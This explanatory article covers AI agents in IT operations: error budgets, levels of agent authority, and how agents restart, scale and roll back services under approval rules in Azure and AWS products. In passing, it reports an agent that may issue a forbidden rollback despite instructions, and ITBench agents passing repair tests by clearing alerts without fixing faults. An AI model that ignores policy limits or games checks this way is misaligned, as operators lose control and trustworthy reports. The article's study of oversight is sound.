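# AI agents in IT operations: autonomous restarts, infrastructure scaling and the shift from productivity to governance

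## What does it mean for an AI agent to run IT systems?

IT operations is the work of keeping computer systems running after they are built. Shops, banks and hospitals depend on software that has to work at all hours, so teams of engineers monitor it, find out why it fails and restore it. In the last few years, engineers have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose what to examine and what to do next. Some agents only examine systems and report what they find, while others can restart a failing program, run it on more machines or restore an earlier version, in some cases without human approval.

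A service is a program that answers requests from users or other programs, such as one that takes payments or one that keeps the shopping basket. Teams run several identical copies of each service, called replicas, to share the load and to survive the loss of a machine. Each replica usually runs in a container, a package that holds the program and everything it needs. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, starts containers across a pool of machines and keeps the number of replicas at the level the team has set. Production means the live systems that users depend on, as opposed to test copies.

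Teams also need a way to decide when a service is failing, since some requests always fail. Site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google more than twenty years ago, uses numerical targets for this. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's book on SRE, starts with an indicator, which is something a team can measure, such as a service's response time. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that indicator, such as 99% of calls finishing in under 100 milliseconds. The error budget is the rate at which the team allows itself to miss the target. Suppose a payment service has to answer 99.9% of its requests correctly and receives ten million a month. Its error budget is ten thousand failures a month. If traffic is even, one hour in which half of all requests fail would use up about 70% of that budget. The team can release new versions freely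 while it has budget left, but has reason to hold back once the budget is used up.

### One incident, from alert to recovery

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example of an incident, a period when a service misses its service level objective (SLO) or is at credible risk of missing it. A team releases a new version of a payment service that keeps objects in a cache, a store of data for reuse, with no size limit. As memory fills up, the program has to pause more and more often to reclaim it (garbage collection), which delays payment calls. The checkout service that made those calls times out and sends them again. The repeated calls add to the payment service's original load, latency climbs, and the service misses its SLO.

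An alert goes to the engineer on call. It identifies a symptom, slow payments, but not the cause. To find the cause, the engineer turns to telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. Metrics are measurements tracked over time, and here one of them would show memory rising since the release. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they work, and here they might be full of timeouts. Traces record the path of one request through the services and how long it spent in each. The engineer can also check the deployment record, which lists what changed and when.

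None of this necessarily points directly to the cause. Retries and queues spread symptoms to other services, so a healthy service can look worse than the faulty one. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, which may not be the first event or the largest anomaly. In the payment case, the root cause is the release's configuration.

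The engineer can now restart the service, add replicas or roll the service back to its previous version. Restarting empties the cache, so latency falls and customers can pay again, but the leak starts over. Adding replicas spreads the load, but every new copy runs the same faulty version and will also fill up. Rolling back removes the cause. Even then, the incident is not over until latency is back within the objective and the queues behind the payment service have drained.

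A restart can still be the right first step because it gives engineers time to find the fault. Engineers call any action that restores service a mitigation, even if the fault remains. But the problem can recur, and the restart also erases the memory contents that might have shown what was filling the cache. Operational actions change the evidence as well as the system, so whoever acts next has different facts to work from.

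Runbooks and change management shape what the engineer may do. A runbook is a written or scripted procedure for a known problem, such as what to check and then try when payment latency passes a threshold. Change management requires someone to review and approve a change before it reaches production. *Agent System Operations* (2026), another survey, counts change control among the core practices of SRE, along with monitoring, alerting and SLO management. During an incident, review delays the fix while customers cannot pay, but an unreviewed change may make matters worse.

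### From scripts to agents

Software has been taking over parts of this work for a long time. Google's history of its automation illustrates the usual path with a database failover, the switch from a broken main database to a standby. At first, a person does it by hand. Then one engineer keeps a script for it in a home directory. Later, everyone shares a general script, and then the database ships with its own. Finally, the database detects the problem and switches over automatically.

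The company automated failovers of its advertising database out of necessity. Each one took 30 to 90 minutes, and after a move to shared machines the team had to expect several a week. To stay within the error budget, each could cause no more than 30 seconds of downtime, which was impossible if a person had to be involved. In 2009 the team finished a program named Decider, which completed failovers in under 30 seconds 95% of the time, and the loss of a single database task no longer woke anyone up. Software was therefore acting unattended on a revenue-earning production system at least seventeen years ago.

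The same history includes a case where automation caused trouble. Engineers had set up a storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage configured and was safe to wipe, so it wiped every machine in the cluster. Copies elsewhere saved the data. The process followed its rule correctly, but the rule rested on an assumption that was no longer true, and the process had no way to check it.

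IBM warned in 2001 that systems were growing too complex for people to manage. As a remedy, two of its researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), proposed in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that each component should have a software manager running a loop. The manager monitors the component, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at each step. In their example, tests find faulty output in three of five new modules minutes after an accounting system is upgraded, and the system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic program then uses the log files and the dependencies between modules to work out which of the three is to blame, and sends a ticket to a developer.

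That is almost exactly what vendors now sell as an operations agent. Kephart and Chess also foresaw that automated functions would first collect information for administrators, later suggest courses of action, and only then make and carry out lower-level decisions, as the technology improved "and our faith in them grows".

The narrow end of the vision reached everyday use first. Kubernetes restarts a container that fails, replaces lost copies and stops sending traffic to unhealthy ones. Its controllers compare the state of the system with the state the team has declared and correct any difference. Autoscalers handle load similarly, adding copies when a measured value passes a target. All this happens many times a day without anyone's approval, and it works because the response is fixed in advance. In the payment incident, Kubernetes might keep restarting the leaking container indefinitely,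 each time it ran out of memory. According to its documentation, Kubernetes can restart containers, but people have to deal with the underlying application error separately.

The analysis half of the loop developed separately. In 2016 the research firm Gartner coined the term AIOps for the use of machine learning on operational data. Early methods turned telemetry into anomaly scores and labels. Later ones used a map of which services call which to try to distinguish the fault that started an incident from the symptoms that followed. Zhao and colleagues describe most of these methods as fixed pipelines that run the same kind of input through the same model and produce a score or a ranked list of suspected causes. An engineer still has to interpret the output and decide what to do.

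In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) note that automating operations is not new. They argue that what is new is a language model's ability to work across telemetry, tickets, runbooks, dashboards and configuration files, and to combine previously scattered tasks into one loop of reading, reasoning and acting. Much of the information an engineer needs during an incident is written in prose, such as handover notes and messages attached to code changes, which earlier automation could make little use of.

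Automatic restarts and scaling are old, and even choosing between several actions is not wholly new. Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures affecting virtual machines, already took preventive action from a limited set. An AI operations agent differs in how it arrives at its action. Without following a sequence written in advance, it can find that latency is up, query the traces, see that several services could still be the cause, check what was deployed that afternoon, and choose a rollback where a fixed rule would have triggered another restart. Zhao and colleagues define such an agent by its ability to select the next observation or a bounded action from the current state of the investigation, not by its production of fluent text.

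Their formal test draws a less clear line. A system counts as agentic if it shows at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a persistent record of the investigation, repeated selection of observations or tools, and a decision to stop, escalate or act on new evidence. An ordinary autoscaler might pass if the test is read literally, since it has a target and acts on fresh measurements. The third property is mainly what separates agents from earlier automation.

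This flexibility makes agents less predictable. *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser's account of how Google uses agents in its own operations, describes today's AI-based systems as very powerful and "not always deterministic", so the same alert may not lead to the same steps twice. Bilal and colleagues add that an agent combines interpretation and execution in one flow. With the right permissions, it can go directly from misreading a dashboard to making a change that takes a service down, without the pause in which a person might notice the mistake before typing a command. Google accordingly leaves working automation in place. Malesevic and Heiser say that processes which conventional software already handles well do not need replacing, and on that view agents are for the cases that fixed rules cannot settle.

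### Five levels of authority

"AI runs our operations" can describe a program that summarises alerts or one that rolls back releases at night. Zhao and colleagues rank systems by the strongest action each takes without a new human decision. The examples below apply their five levels to the payment incident.

| Level | What the system does | Example | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores, sorts or ranks the data it receives | Puts the payment service at the top of a list of suspects | Interpreting the result and acting on it |
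| L1, copilot | Retrieves, summarises and recommends | Sums up the alerts and suggests a look at the latest release | Choosing the evidence and carrying out every step |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | Compares memory use before and after the release and names the release as the cause | Approving the conclusion and making all changes |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepares a limited action, or executes one that a person has explicitly approved | Prepares the rollback and runs it when the engineer clicks "approve" | Authorising the action |
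| L4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and executes reversible actions that people approved in advance | Rolls the release back at 3 a.m. and checks that latency recovers | Setting the policy and reviewing exceptions |

The large step is from L2 to L3, where the system gains write access, the permission to change things. Up to L2, a mistaken diagnosis wastes an engineer's time and may prolong an outage if the engineer believes it. From L3 upwards, a mistake can itself cause an outage. At L3, a person still decides whether to make the change after seeing the diagnosis, but at L4 that person decides in advance, before anyone knows the details of the incident.

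The scale measures authority, which is easy to confuse with capability. An agent may diagnose memory leaks better than anyone on the team and still sit at L2, because its credentials only let it read. A simple controller may carry out one pre-approved recovery action all day with no general ability to diagnose anything. Capability is a property of the model and its tools, and engineers can try to measure it in tests. Authority is something an organisation grants, through permissions and approval rules, and it can withdraw the grant in a minute without touching the model. Bilal and colleagues make the point formally. They write each rung $k$ of their own ladder as

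$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

where the first term is the set of tools the agent may use to look, the second the set it may use to change things, and $G_k$ the checks it cannot bypass, such as approvals and rules for rolling back. The quality of the model appears nowhere in the expression.

In Zhao and colleagues' formulation, further observations can reduce an agent's uncertainty about the cause, but they cannot relax the policy that limits its actions. An agent that is 99% sure that a rollback is the right fix but lacks permission to perform it should stop and call someone. The distinction between diagnosing a problem and being allowed to act on it also matters when reading published claims, because only two of the 22 language-model systems that the survey audited had used write access in their makers' evaluations.

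Evidence of capability is still part of the case for granting authority, since no sensible team lets an agent that diagnoses faults poorly roll back releases. Some scales therefore combine the two. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues in reliability engineering at Google, also numbers its levels from L0 to L4, but its L0 means manual work and its L4 means a system that can handle a whole incident, even one that no simple playbook covers. That top level describes what a system is able to do as much as what it is allowed to do. The survey by Zhao and colleagues has no equivalent, because its L4 stops at pre-approved actions. The levels in between also differ. An agent that rolls back a release only after an engineer approves is at L3 in the survey but at L2 on Google's scale, where L3 needs no approval.

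## How does an agent get from an alert to a restart or a scaling change?

An operations agent works in a loop. It gathers evidence, decides what to check or do next, and looks at the result before deciding again. Microsoft describes an example incident in the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent. At 3:47 a.m. an alert reports high memory use on a program called prod-api. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30 and is now at 94%, with no recent deployment. It also retrieves a note that a restart resolved a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart, an engineer approves it, memory use drops to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

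That may be too early. Memory that climbs for two hours with no release to explain it suggests a leak. The January note is a reason to restart, but also evidence that the last restart did not remove the cause. If memory was near 42% at 1:30 and starts climbing again immediately, the same alert will fire at about six.

### From the alert to a diagnosis

An alert fires when a measurement crosses a threshold. One fault can set off many alerts because the services that depend on the faulty one also slow down. In the payment incident, slow payments and checkout timeouts would each raise an alert, and the agent has to work out that they share a cause. If it treats the timeouts as a separate incident, it may roll back the checkout service, which is healthy.

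*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that leaves this grouping to the agent. The environment injects about sixty faults in an hour into a running demonstration application, such as an online shop, and applies 44 alerting rules to its telemetry. Several faults are active at once, and between 39% and 76% of the alerts, depending on the application, fit more than one of them. Zhao and colleagues describe a system, COLA, that instead groups alerts by statistical correlation and passes only the ambiguous pairs to a language model.

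The agent then starts to query the system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) recorded how three agents worked through 90 staged failures on live Kubernetes systems: Stratus, a research agent built for operations, and Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. On average, the agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before they changed anything. Two commands, one that lists the state of the system's parts and one that prints a container's logs, made up around 87% of the reads. Queries for metrics and traces made up 15–17% of tool calls by Stratus, which has its own tools for them, and 2–3% of those by the coding agents. That difference could matter in the payment incident, since the logs would show timeouts but the rise in memory since the release would appear in the metrics.

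Raw output still needs context before it counts as evidence. Zhao and colleagues want each fact to be recorded with the component it concerns, the time range, the normal value for comparison, the query that produced it and the software version. The version matters because log formats change between releases, and an agent could mistake a new format for new behaviour. Missing data needs to be recorded too. Otherwise the best-monitored service looks the most suspicious because it produces the most evidence.

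Several explanations usually fit the initial evidence. Payments could be slow because of the new release, a surge in traffic or a slow database. If the release is at fault, any replicas still on the old version should show flat memory. A surge should show up in the request counts, and a slow database in the traces. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent keep a list of such hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, and choose the query that would best distinguish between them.

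The agents that Clark and colleagues tested instead treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the researchers set an invalid password on a database, and a service that depended on it crashed. The agents often blamed a low memory limit, even though they had seen that the network connection to the database worked while the login failed, which points to the password. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times and still settled on memory. In another problem, the fault was a missing setting on a shop's frontend, and neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run.

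After a wrong diagnosis, an agent can detect that its repair has not worked and try again. Stratus, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and without added noise in the system, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. The extra attempts take time in a test cluster, but on a production system each one is another change to something that customers are using.

### Choosing an action and checking that it worked

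Zhao and colleagues give a rule in two parts for the agent's decision $d_t$ at time $t$. With words in place of most of their symbols, the first part is

$$d_t \sim \pi(\text{causes}_t,\ \text{observations}_t,\ \text{dependencies}_t,\ \text{knowledge}_t,\ \text{tools},\ \text{policy})$$

The decision can be to run a query, run a test, take an action, ask a human for help or stop. The agent's procedure for choosing, $\pi$, uses its current view of the candidate causes, all its observations so far and the map of component dependencies. It also uses runbooks, past incidents and other knowledge, the catalogue of tools, and the policy and permissions. The tilde means that the choice can involve chance.

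The second part applies only if the decision is an action, $a_t$:

$$a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}}$$

The action has to be in the set that the agent may take at that moment without asking a person.

The policy is one of the inputs, so the agent can take it into account. But a model given the instruction "no rollbacks without approval" may still issue a rollback. For the second part of the rule to hold, something outside the model has to compare each action with the allowed set. The set also has a time index, because the same action can be acceptable at one time and not at another. Restarting one replica is reasonable while the other nine are healthy, but much less so when three of them have failed.

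The survey's reference architecture divides this work among four parts, which it calls planes.

| Plane | What it does | In the payment incident | What goes wrong if it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Turns telemetry, code, configuration and change records into dated facts about named components | Memory on the new payment version has risen since the release | The agent combines data from different components or periods |
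| Cognitive | Holds the map of the system and the competing hypotheses, and selects the next step | Compares replicas on the old and new versions | The agent commits to an early explanation |
| Tool | Offers defined read, test and write operations through a broker, a program that checks permissions, parameters and budgets | Accepts a rollback request only with a valid service and version | Commands bypass the policy and the audit record |
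| Assurance | Looks for contradictions, and checks preconditions, approvals and results | Confirms that the old version is available, then that latency has recovered | A wrong diagnosis becomes an unsafe change |

The agent can repeat the read path as often as its budget allows. Every write must pass through the assurance plane, where people also approve or correct the agent's decisions. The result of each write comes back as new evidence.

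Zhao and colleagues call for three steps before an agent makes a change: checking preconditions, analyzing what else the change will affect and, where the platform offers one, running a preview. Microsoft's agent performs some checks of this kind, looking for locks that forbid changes to a resource and refusing to run delete commands. These checks establish whether the agent may restart prod-api, but not whether the rest of the service can carry the load during the restart.

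After the write, the agent has to check whether the service recovered. A successful response from the platform shows only that the command went through, and a cleared alert does not prove recovery either. Clark and colleagues point to ITBench, an earlier set of tests, in which a program that kept restarting containers could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by clearing the alerts without fixing the defects. *SREGym* therefore inspects the state of the system itself, and *SRE-Marathon* requires the symptom to disappear and not return. In the payment incident, latency would be low five minutes after a restart, but the memory trend an hour later would show the leak.

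Choosing the right fix first also saves time. Tian and colleagues describe two runs in which a service had received a faulty image tag, the label that specifies which version of a program Kubernetes should run. Both services needed a rollback. One agent found the service and rolled it back three minutes after the fault began. In the other run, on a different application, Claude Code also identified the right service, but it first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a third that the policy layer rejected. It didn't roll the service back until two minutes before the test removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

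### Restarting

A restart clears whatever a program has accumulated while running, such as a full memory or a stuck connection. It doesn't change the code or configuration, so a problem caused by either will come back.

Even so, a restart is sometimes part of the fix. In a metastable failure, a brief disturbance causes an overload that sustains itself after the disturbance ends. Clark and colleagues staged one in a hotel-booking application whose internal calls timed out after 50 milliseconds and allowed 30 retries. At 3,000 requests a second, a short spell of CPU stress made the calls time out together. One call could become 31, and the retries kept the system overloaded. To fix this type of failure, the agent has to correct the faulty setting, lift the resource limit that made the system vulnerable, and restart the application to give it a clean start.

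A restart cannot be undone, because it destroys the old process and its memory. A service that keeps its data outside the process usually loses little beyond its cache and the requests in progress, though it sends more queries to the database until the cache refills. If the agent expects to need the memory contents for its diagnosis, it has to save a copy before the restart.

The service also loses capacity during the restart. If ten replicas each run at 70% of capacity and two restart at the same time, the other eight run at 87.5%. If three restart, the other seven run at 100%, and any extra request has to wait. Clients that time out and retry then add to the load. To keep every replica below 80%, a team can restart only one at a time, which puts the other nine at 78%.

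"Restart the payment service" is therefore an incomplete instruction. A safe version also states how many replicas may restart together and how many must be healthy beforehand. Restarts were common in the *SREGym* tests, where the command that Claude Code and Codex used to restart services made up 29–40% of their changes.

### Scaling out

Scaling out adds replicas. It helps when the existing ones have too much work, and Kubernetes can do it without an agent. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the documentation for its standard autoscaler, gives the rule as

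$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{current metric}}{\text{target metric}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose, as an illustration, that a team sets a target of 60% CPU and ten replicas average 90%. The rule gives 10 × 90 / 60 = 15, so the autoscaler adds five. If the load spreads evenly, all fifteen then run at 60%.

By default, the autoscaler repeats this calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing if the metric is within 10% of the target. It adds replicas immediately but is slower to remove them. Before scaling down, it uses the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes, so that a short dip in traffic does not remove capacity the service will soon need again.

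The rule doesn't account for why CPU is high or what the new replicas will need. Suppose each replica opens 20 connections to a database that accepts 200, so the ten original replicas already use all of them. The autoscaler starts five more replicas, which can't open any of the 100 connections they need. If these replicas still receive an equal share of traffic, a third of all requests now fail.

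Meanwhile, average CPU across all fifteen replicas falls to 40%. The ten working replicas run at 60% because they handle only two thirds of the traffic, and the other five do almost nothing except return errors. The rule now gives 15 × 40 / 60 = 10, so after five minutes the autoscaler removes five replicas. If those are the failing ones, CPU on the rest goes back to 90% and the cycle starts again.

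A readiness check, which keeps a replica out of traffic until it can work, would prevent the failed requests but would not relieve the original ten replicas. When the autoscaler considers adding replicas, it counts any that are not yet ready as using no CPU. Ten replicas at 90% and five at 0% average 60%, which meets the target, so the autoscaler adds no more and the working replicas stay as busy as before. Running out of database connections is familiar enough that *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a collection of test incidents, includes it among its 57 types of fault.

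Delay also makes the rule less reliable, because traffic may change before the new replicas are ready. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites a survey of 60 studies of autoscaling with machine learning. The survey found that late measurements and slow execution are still the main unsolved problems.

Scaling out is easy to reverse if the replicas finish their current requests before shutting down. The customer still pays for the extra machines, however, and some attackers trigger scaling to exhaust a customer's budget. Extra replicas can also hide a fault by spreading the load of an inefficient release until the alert stops. The team may then pay for them for months without looking for the cause.

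### Scaling up, rolling back and changing configuration

Scaling up gives each replica more CPU or memory. This is the right repair when a program legitimately needs more than its limit allows. If the program has a memory leak, a higher limit only delays the failure. A program that fills two gigabytes in four hours will fill four gigabytes in about eight. In the *SREGym* tests, low memory limits were among the false leads that agents followed, and raising the limit left the real fault in place. The setting is easy to change back, but a program that has grown into the extra memory may crash when the old limit is restored. On some platforms, changing the limit itself restarts the replica.

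A rollback removes a fault that arrived with a release, along with everything else in that release, which may include a security fix. A team can normally undo the rollback by deploying the newer version again, but the older version may be unable to read the current data if, for example, the new release changed the format of stored orders. An agent should check for this before it rolls back, because recovering from that mistake can take much longer than the original incident.

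A rollback also doesn't help when something other than a recent change caused the fault. Tian and colleagues took the mix of faults for their test from an earlier study of high-severity incidents at a large cloud service. In that study, code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of incidents and deployment problems for another 13.2%. An agent therefore has good reason to check recent changes early. But nearly half of the incidents had other causes, such as problems with infrastructure or dependencies on other services, and even a code bug may be much older than the latest release.

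Configuration changes cover the widest range, from timeouts and network ports to switches that turn a feature off. They can be the most precise repair, since an agent can correct one wrong value and leave the rest of the release alone, but they can also do the most damage in one step if many services share the setting. The agent can easily undo a change if it has recorded the old value, though this does not restore requests that failed in the meantime. If the agent makes a change directly on the running system, the next deployment can overwrite it with the team's stored configuration. The fault then returns, possibly weeks later, and the engineer on call may not know about the earlier fix.

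The choice among these actions depends partly on the agent. On the same set of problems, Stratus most often edited settings directly, while the two coding agents most often restarted services. Knowing which incidents an agent will handle is therefore not enough to predict which changes it will make.

### Agents and autoscalers on the same service

An agent can find out why CPU is high before it adds capacity. *ORACL* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoscaler that does this with a language model. The system turns measurements into a written description of the service. The model then names likely causes, rules out actions that would not address them and recommends an allocation, which a separate module verifies before execution. In the paper's own experiments, this improved quality of service by a modest 6% in short-term scenarios.

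In the database illustration, an agent could see in the logs that connections are being refused and reduce each replica's share from 20 to 13. Fifteen replicas would then open 195 connections, and all the replicas could work. The agent would still have to check that 13 connections are enough for each replica's traffic. The fixed rule could not produce this repair because it does not include the number of connections.

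The fixed rule is better at arithmetic, however. Bai and colleagues warn that language models may not reliably distinguish 80% CPU from 85%, so *ORACL* converts such figures into labels like "medium" and "high" and leaves traffic forecasts to a separate component. For ten replicas with a 60% target, the Kubernetes rule always gives 14 replicas at 80% and 15 at 85%. The autoscaler is also much faster. The quickest agent in the *SREGym* tests took an average of 114 seconds to submit a diagnosis, and the autoscaler runs its loop seven times in that period. It makes sense to leave ordinary changes in traffic to the autoscaler and to use an agent when more replicas do not help.

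An agent and an autoscaler conflict when both change the number of replicas. Suppose an agent increases the ten replicas at 90% load from the earlier example to 20, this time without the database limit. The load on each falls to 45%, the autoscaler's rule gives 20 × 45 / 60 = 15, and after five minutes the autoscaler removes five replicas. If the agent has no information about the autoscaler, it may treat the missing replicas as a new fault and set the number to 20 again. A similar conflict can occur, according to the Kubernetes documentation, when someone applies a configuration file with a fixed number of replicas while an autoscaler is active.

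The Kubernetes documentation recommends deleting the replica count from the file, but the count then defaults to one. If an agent deletes the line and applies the file without further precautions, Kubernetes starts shutting down every replica except one. To avoid this, the agent would need to follow the documentation's full sequence of steps. An agent might also set the count to zero, perhaps to stop a faulty service briefly. An autoscaler whose minimum is above zero then stops adjusting the service until someone changes the count or the minimum by hand, so the service stays at zero even as requests arrive.

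To keep 20 replicas running, an agent should therefore raise the autoscaler's minimum to 20. The autoscaler can then add more if traffic grows, but it will not remove the capacity the agent added.

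## What do today's deployments let agents do, and what do they save?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, each sell an operations agent that can change production systems. Microsoft released Azure SRE Agent to all customers in March 2026, and AWS released AWS DevOps Agent, now called AWS Ops Agent, shortly afterwards. Both can investigate an alert on their own, but they differ in what they are allowed to do next and in how much the customer must enable first.

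### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent reads whatever telemetry, deployment history and source code a team connects to it. A new agent has read-only access to the team's Azure resources until someone grants it more. It can then run nearly any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow. For example, it can restart a web application, resize a virtual machine or create a role assignment, which gives a person or program new permissions. Microsoft blocks delete commands and every command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys.

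According to Microsoft's *Run Modes* documentation, an agent in Review mode proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve it, while an agent in Autonomous mode makes the change and reports it afterwards. A new agent defaults to Review. But each incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a certain kind of incident, has its own setting that overrides the agent's and defaults to Autonomous. Scheduled tasks work the same way. If a team gives the agent permission to restart services, writes a response plan and leaves every setting alone, the agent will restart them without waiting for approval.

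Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, which is stricter than its default for response plans. A team that wants to follow this advice has to change the setting itself. Microsoft also suggests that teams watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching to Autonomous for the kinds they always approve. Some teams may have read Microsoft's older description of the default. *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent* (Mayunk_Jain, 2025) states that by default the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval, which is no longer true for response plans.

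In late 2026 Microsoft extended what the agent can read to AWS and Google Cloud, in a public preview announced on its *azure sre agent* blog page. In Microsoft's example, an inventory application runs on Azure but keeps its data in an Amazon database. When requests start to fail, the agent can check the application's logs on Azure and the database's metrics on AWS. Connections to Google Cloud start with read access.

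Microsoft also offers a much more restricted version to developers who use Azure Container Apps, a service for running containers. A developer opens a session from the application's page and asks, for example, why the latest version failed to start. The agent asks for approval before it reads anything, sees only what the developer has permission to see, and cannot change anything. It proposes a fix, and the developer decides whether to apply it.

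### AWS Ops Agent

Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how the AWS agent handles a firewall that blocks legitimate traffic. An alarm fires when the firewall's metrics or the application's health metrics cross a threshold, and a short chain of AWS services passes it to the agent in a signed message. The agent reads the firewall's logs and rules, the network routes, and the record of recent account changes. The cause is a list of forbidden domains in one of AWS's three scenarios and firewall rules with the wrong priority in another.

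If the agent also has access to the deployment pipeline, it can find the change that introduced the fault and recommend a fix that matches the intended design. It then presents a mitigation plan for a person to review. According to AWS, the plan includes steps to resolve the incident, check that the fix worked and revert the change if necessary.

AWS advises customers to give the agent read-only permissions for investigations. The policy for its access to Kubernetes clusters also allows only viewing. AWS later let the agent make changes through a separate role with more permissions. It created the permissions policy for this feature, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, in June 2026 and documented the feature in August as "directed actions", which are operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform.

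According to AWS's *What's new*, read-only actions are on by default, and actions that create or modify resources are off. To use the actions that are off, a customer has to enable them and register the separate role. An operator then approves the changes, and AWS's audit log attributes every approval and action to that operator.

Some operations remain off limits even after approval. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a hands-on test by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, lists several. The agent will not alter permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can do. It also will not start a virtual machine with a role attached, because it could then use the machine to do things its own role forbids. Microsoft handles this risk differently and lets its agent create role assignments if the agent's own permissions allow it.

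AWS has since made larger repairs possible. Its *Document history* records that in November AWS published guidance on expanded actions in outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty. In December it added instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, with manual steps for the operator and the option to stop or roll back. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that AWS introduced the renamed product at its annual conference, with networking and cost management features still in preview.

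On the survey's scale of authority, AWS's directed actions and Azure's agent in Review mode are at L3, where a person approves each change. Azure's Autonomous mode resembles L4, which allows only reversible, pre-approved actions, but it can exceed that limit. An agent with broad permissions over a group of resources can take nearly any action on them, including irreversible ones such as restarts. To keep the agent within L4, the team has to give it a custom role that permits only a few listed actions.

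### Agents at Adobe and Alibaba Cloud

Some companies have built their own agents. *Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes one that triages alerts for Adobe's e-commerce systems. When an alert arrives, the agent identifies the affected service and retrieves related logs from several systems. It then decides whether to consult the team's handbook, execute a runbook or examine recently deployed code. The agent uses ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning about what it knows and calling a tool to learn more. A runbook can include changes to a system, but the paper's reported results concern diagnosis.

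Alibaba Cloud has integrated an agent named RCAgent into one of its workflows. According to Zhao and colleagues, RCAgent chooses its own queries and returns a root cause, the evidence for it, a proposed solution and the owner of the problem, but it makes no changes itself. Identifying the owner may save as much time as finding the root cause, because an incident sent to the wrong team waits while that team finds out the fault lies elsewhere.

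Other deployed systems do less. Xpert suggests the next diagnostic query but leaves the engineer to run it. During eleven months of operation, SCELM assessed the risk of software changes but did not choose its own tools or act on the result. LLexus drafts responses from runbooks and telemetry, and its designers required a person to be responsible for every change.

### What 22 research systems could do

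These systems are among the 22 that Zhao and colleagues classified in an audit of systems that use language models. They included only systems whose makers had published an evaluation, and they excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. They classified each system by what it did in that evaluation rather than what its makers planned for it.

Fourteen of the 22 systems were copilots (L1), six were read-only investigators (L2), and two could make changes on their own within set limits (L4). Twelve of the 22 worked on diagnosis.

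None of the audited systems was at L3, the arrangement that AWS sells and that Microsoft recommends for production incidents, so the audit contains no evidence on how well L3 works. Useful evidence would include how often engineers catch a bad proposal and whether they still read the proposals after approving many good ones.

Twelve of the systems had evidence from a deployment or a user study, but most of it concerned advice or investigation. Even these evaluations could differ considerably from live work. For example, FLASH, a read-only agent that investigates recurring incidents, was tested on 250 production incidents, and the incidents' owners judged the results. During the tests, however, its tools returned prepared answers instead of querying a live system.

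Nissist, one of the two systems with write access, works from troubleshooting guides and records of past repairs. Engineers write these guides in prose for each other, and Nissist turns them into steps. It executes a step automatically if its engine supports the action, and otherwise hands the step to the engineer on call. In the payment incident, suppose the steps are to restart the service and to roll back the release if memory climbs again. If the team had connected a tool for restarts but none for rollbacks, Nissist would restart the service and leave the rollback to the engineer.

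In such a design, a team that connects a tool also gives the agent authority to use it. This is simple to understand, but it gives the agent the same authority to restart a replica at the peak of a sale as at a quiet hour.

The Nissist study tested the system with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. That is enough to show whether engineers can work with the system and where it confuses them, but not that automatic execution is safe. Even if nothing went wrong in five independent incidents, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. The study also did not analyze rollback or include a controlled comparison in production. Stratus, the other system with write access, has results only from test environments.

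### How far adoption has gone

Gartner forecasts that 70% of enterprises will use AI agents in IT infrastructure operations by 2029, up from under 5% in 2025. The forecast does not measure how much authority those agents will have, because a company can adopt an agent that only summarises alerts. In a survey by HFS Research and the IT services company Infosys, 60% of respondents said that their most advanced agents still did simple rule-based tasks. Infosys has a commercial interest in that finding, since it sells help to companies that want their agents to do more, but the finding is consistent with the audit, in which most systems only gave advice.

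It also fits what Microsoft sees among its customers. In a guide on Microsoft's blog, an author who worked with a customer on web servers writes that teams are comfortable letting an agent read logs and configuration but more cautious about letting it act, so customers typically start with read-only investigation. Delta Air Lines is cautious too. Its chief architect said, according to MarketBeat, that the airline's agents currently work under human supervision. Those agents are not limited to IT operations.

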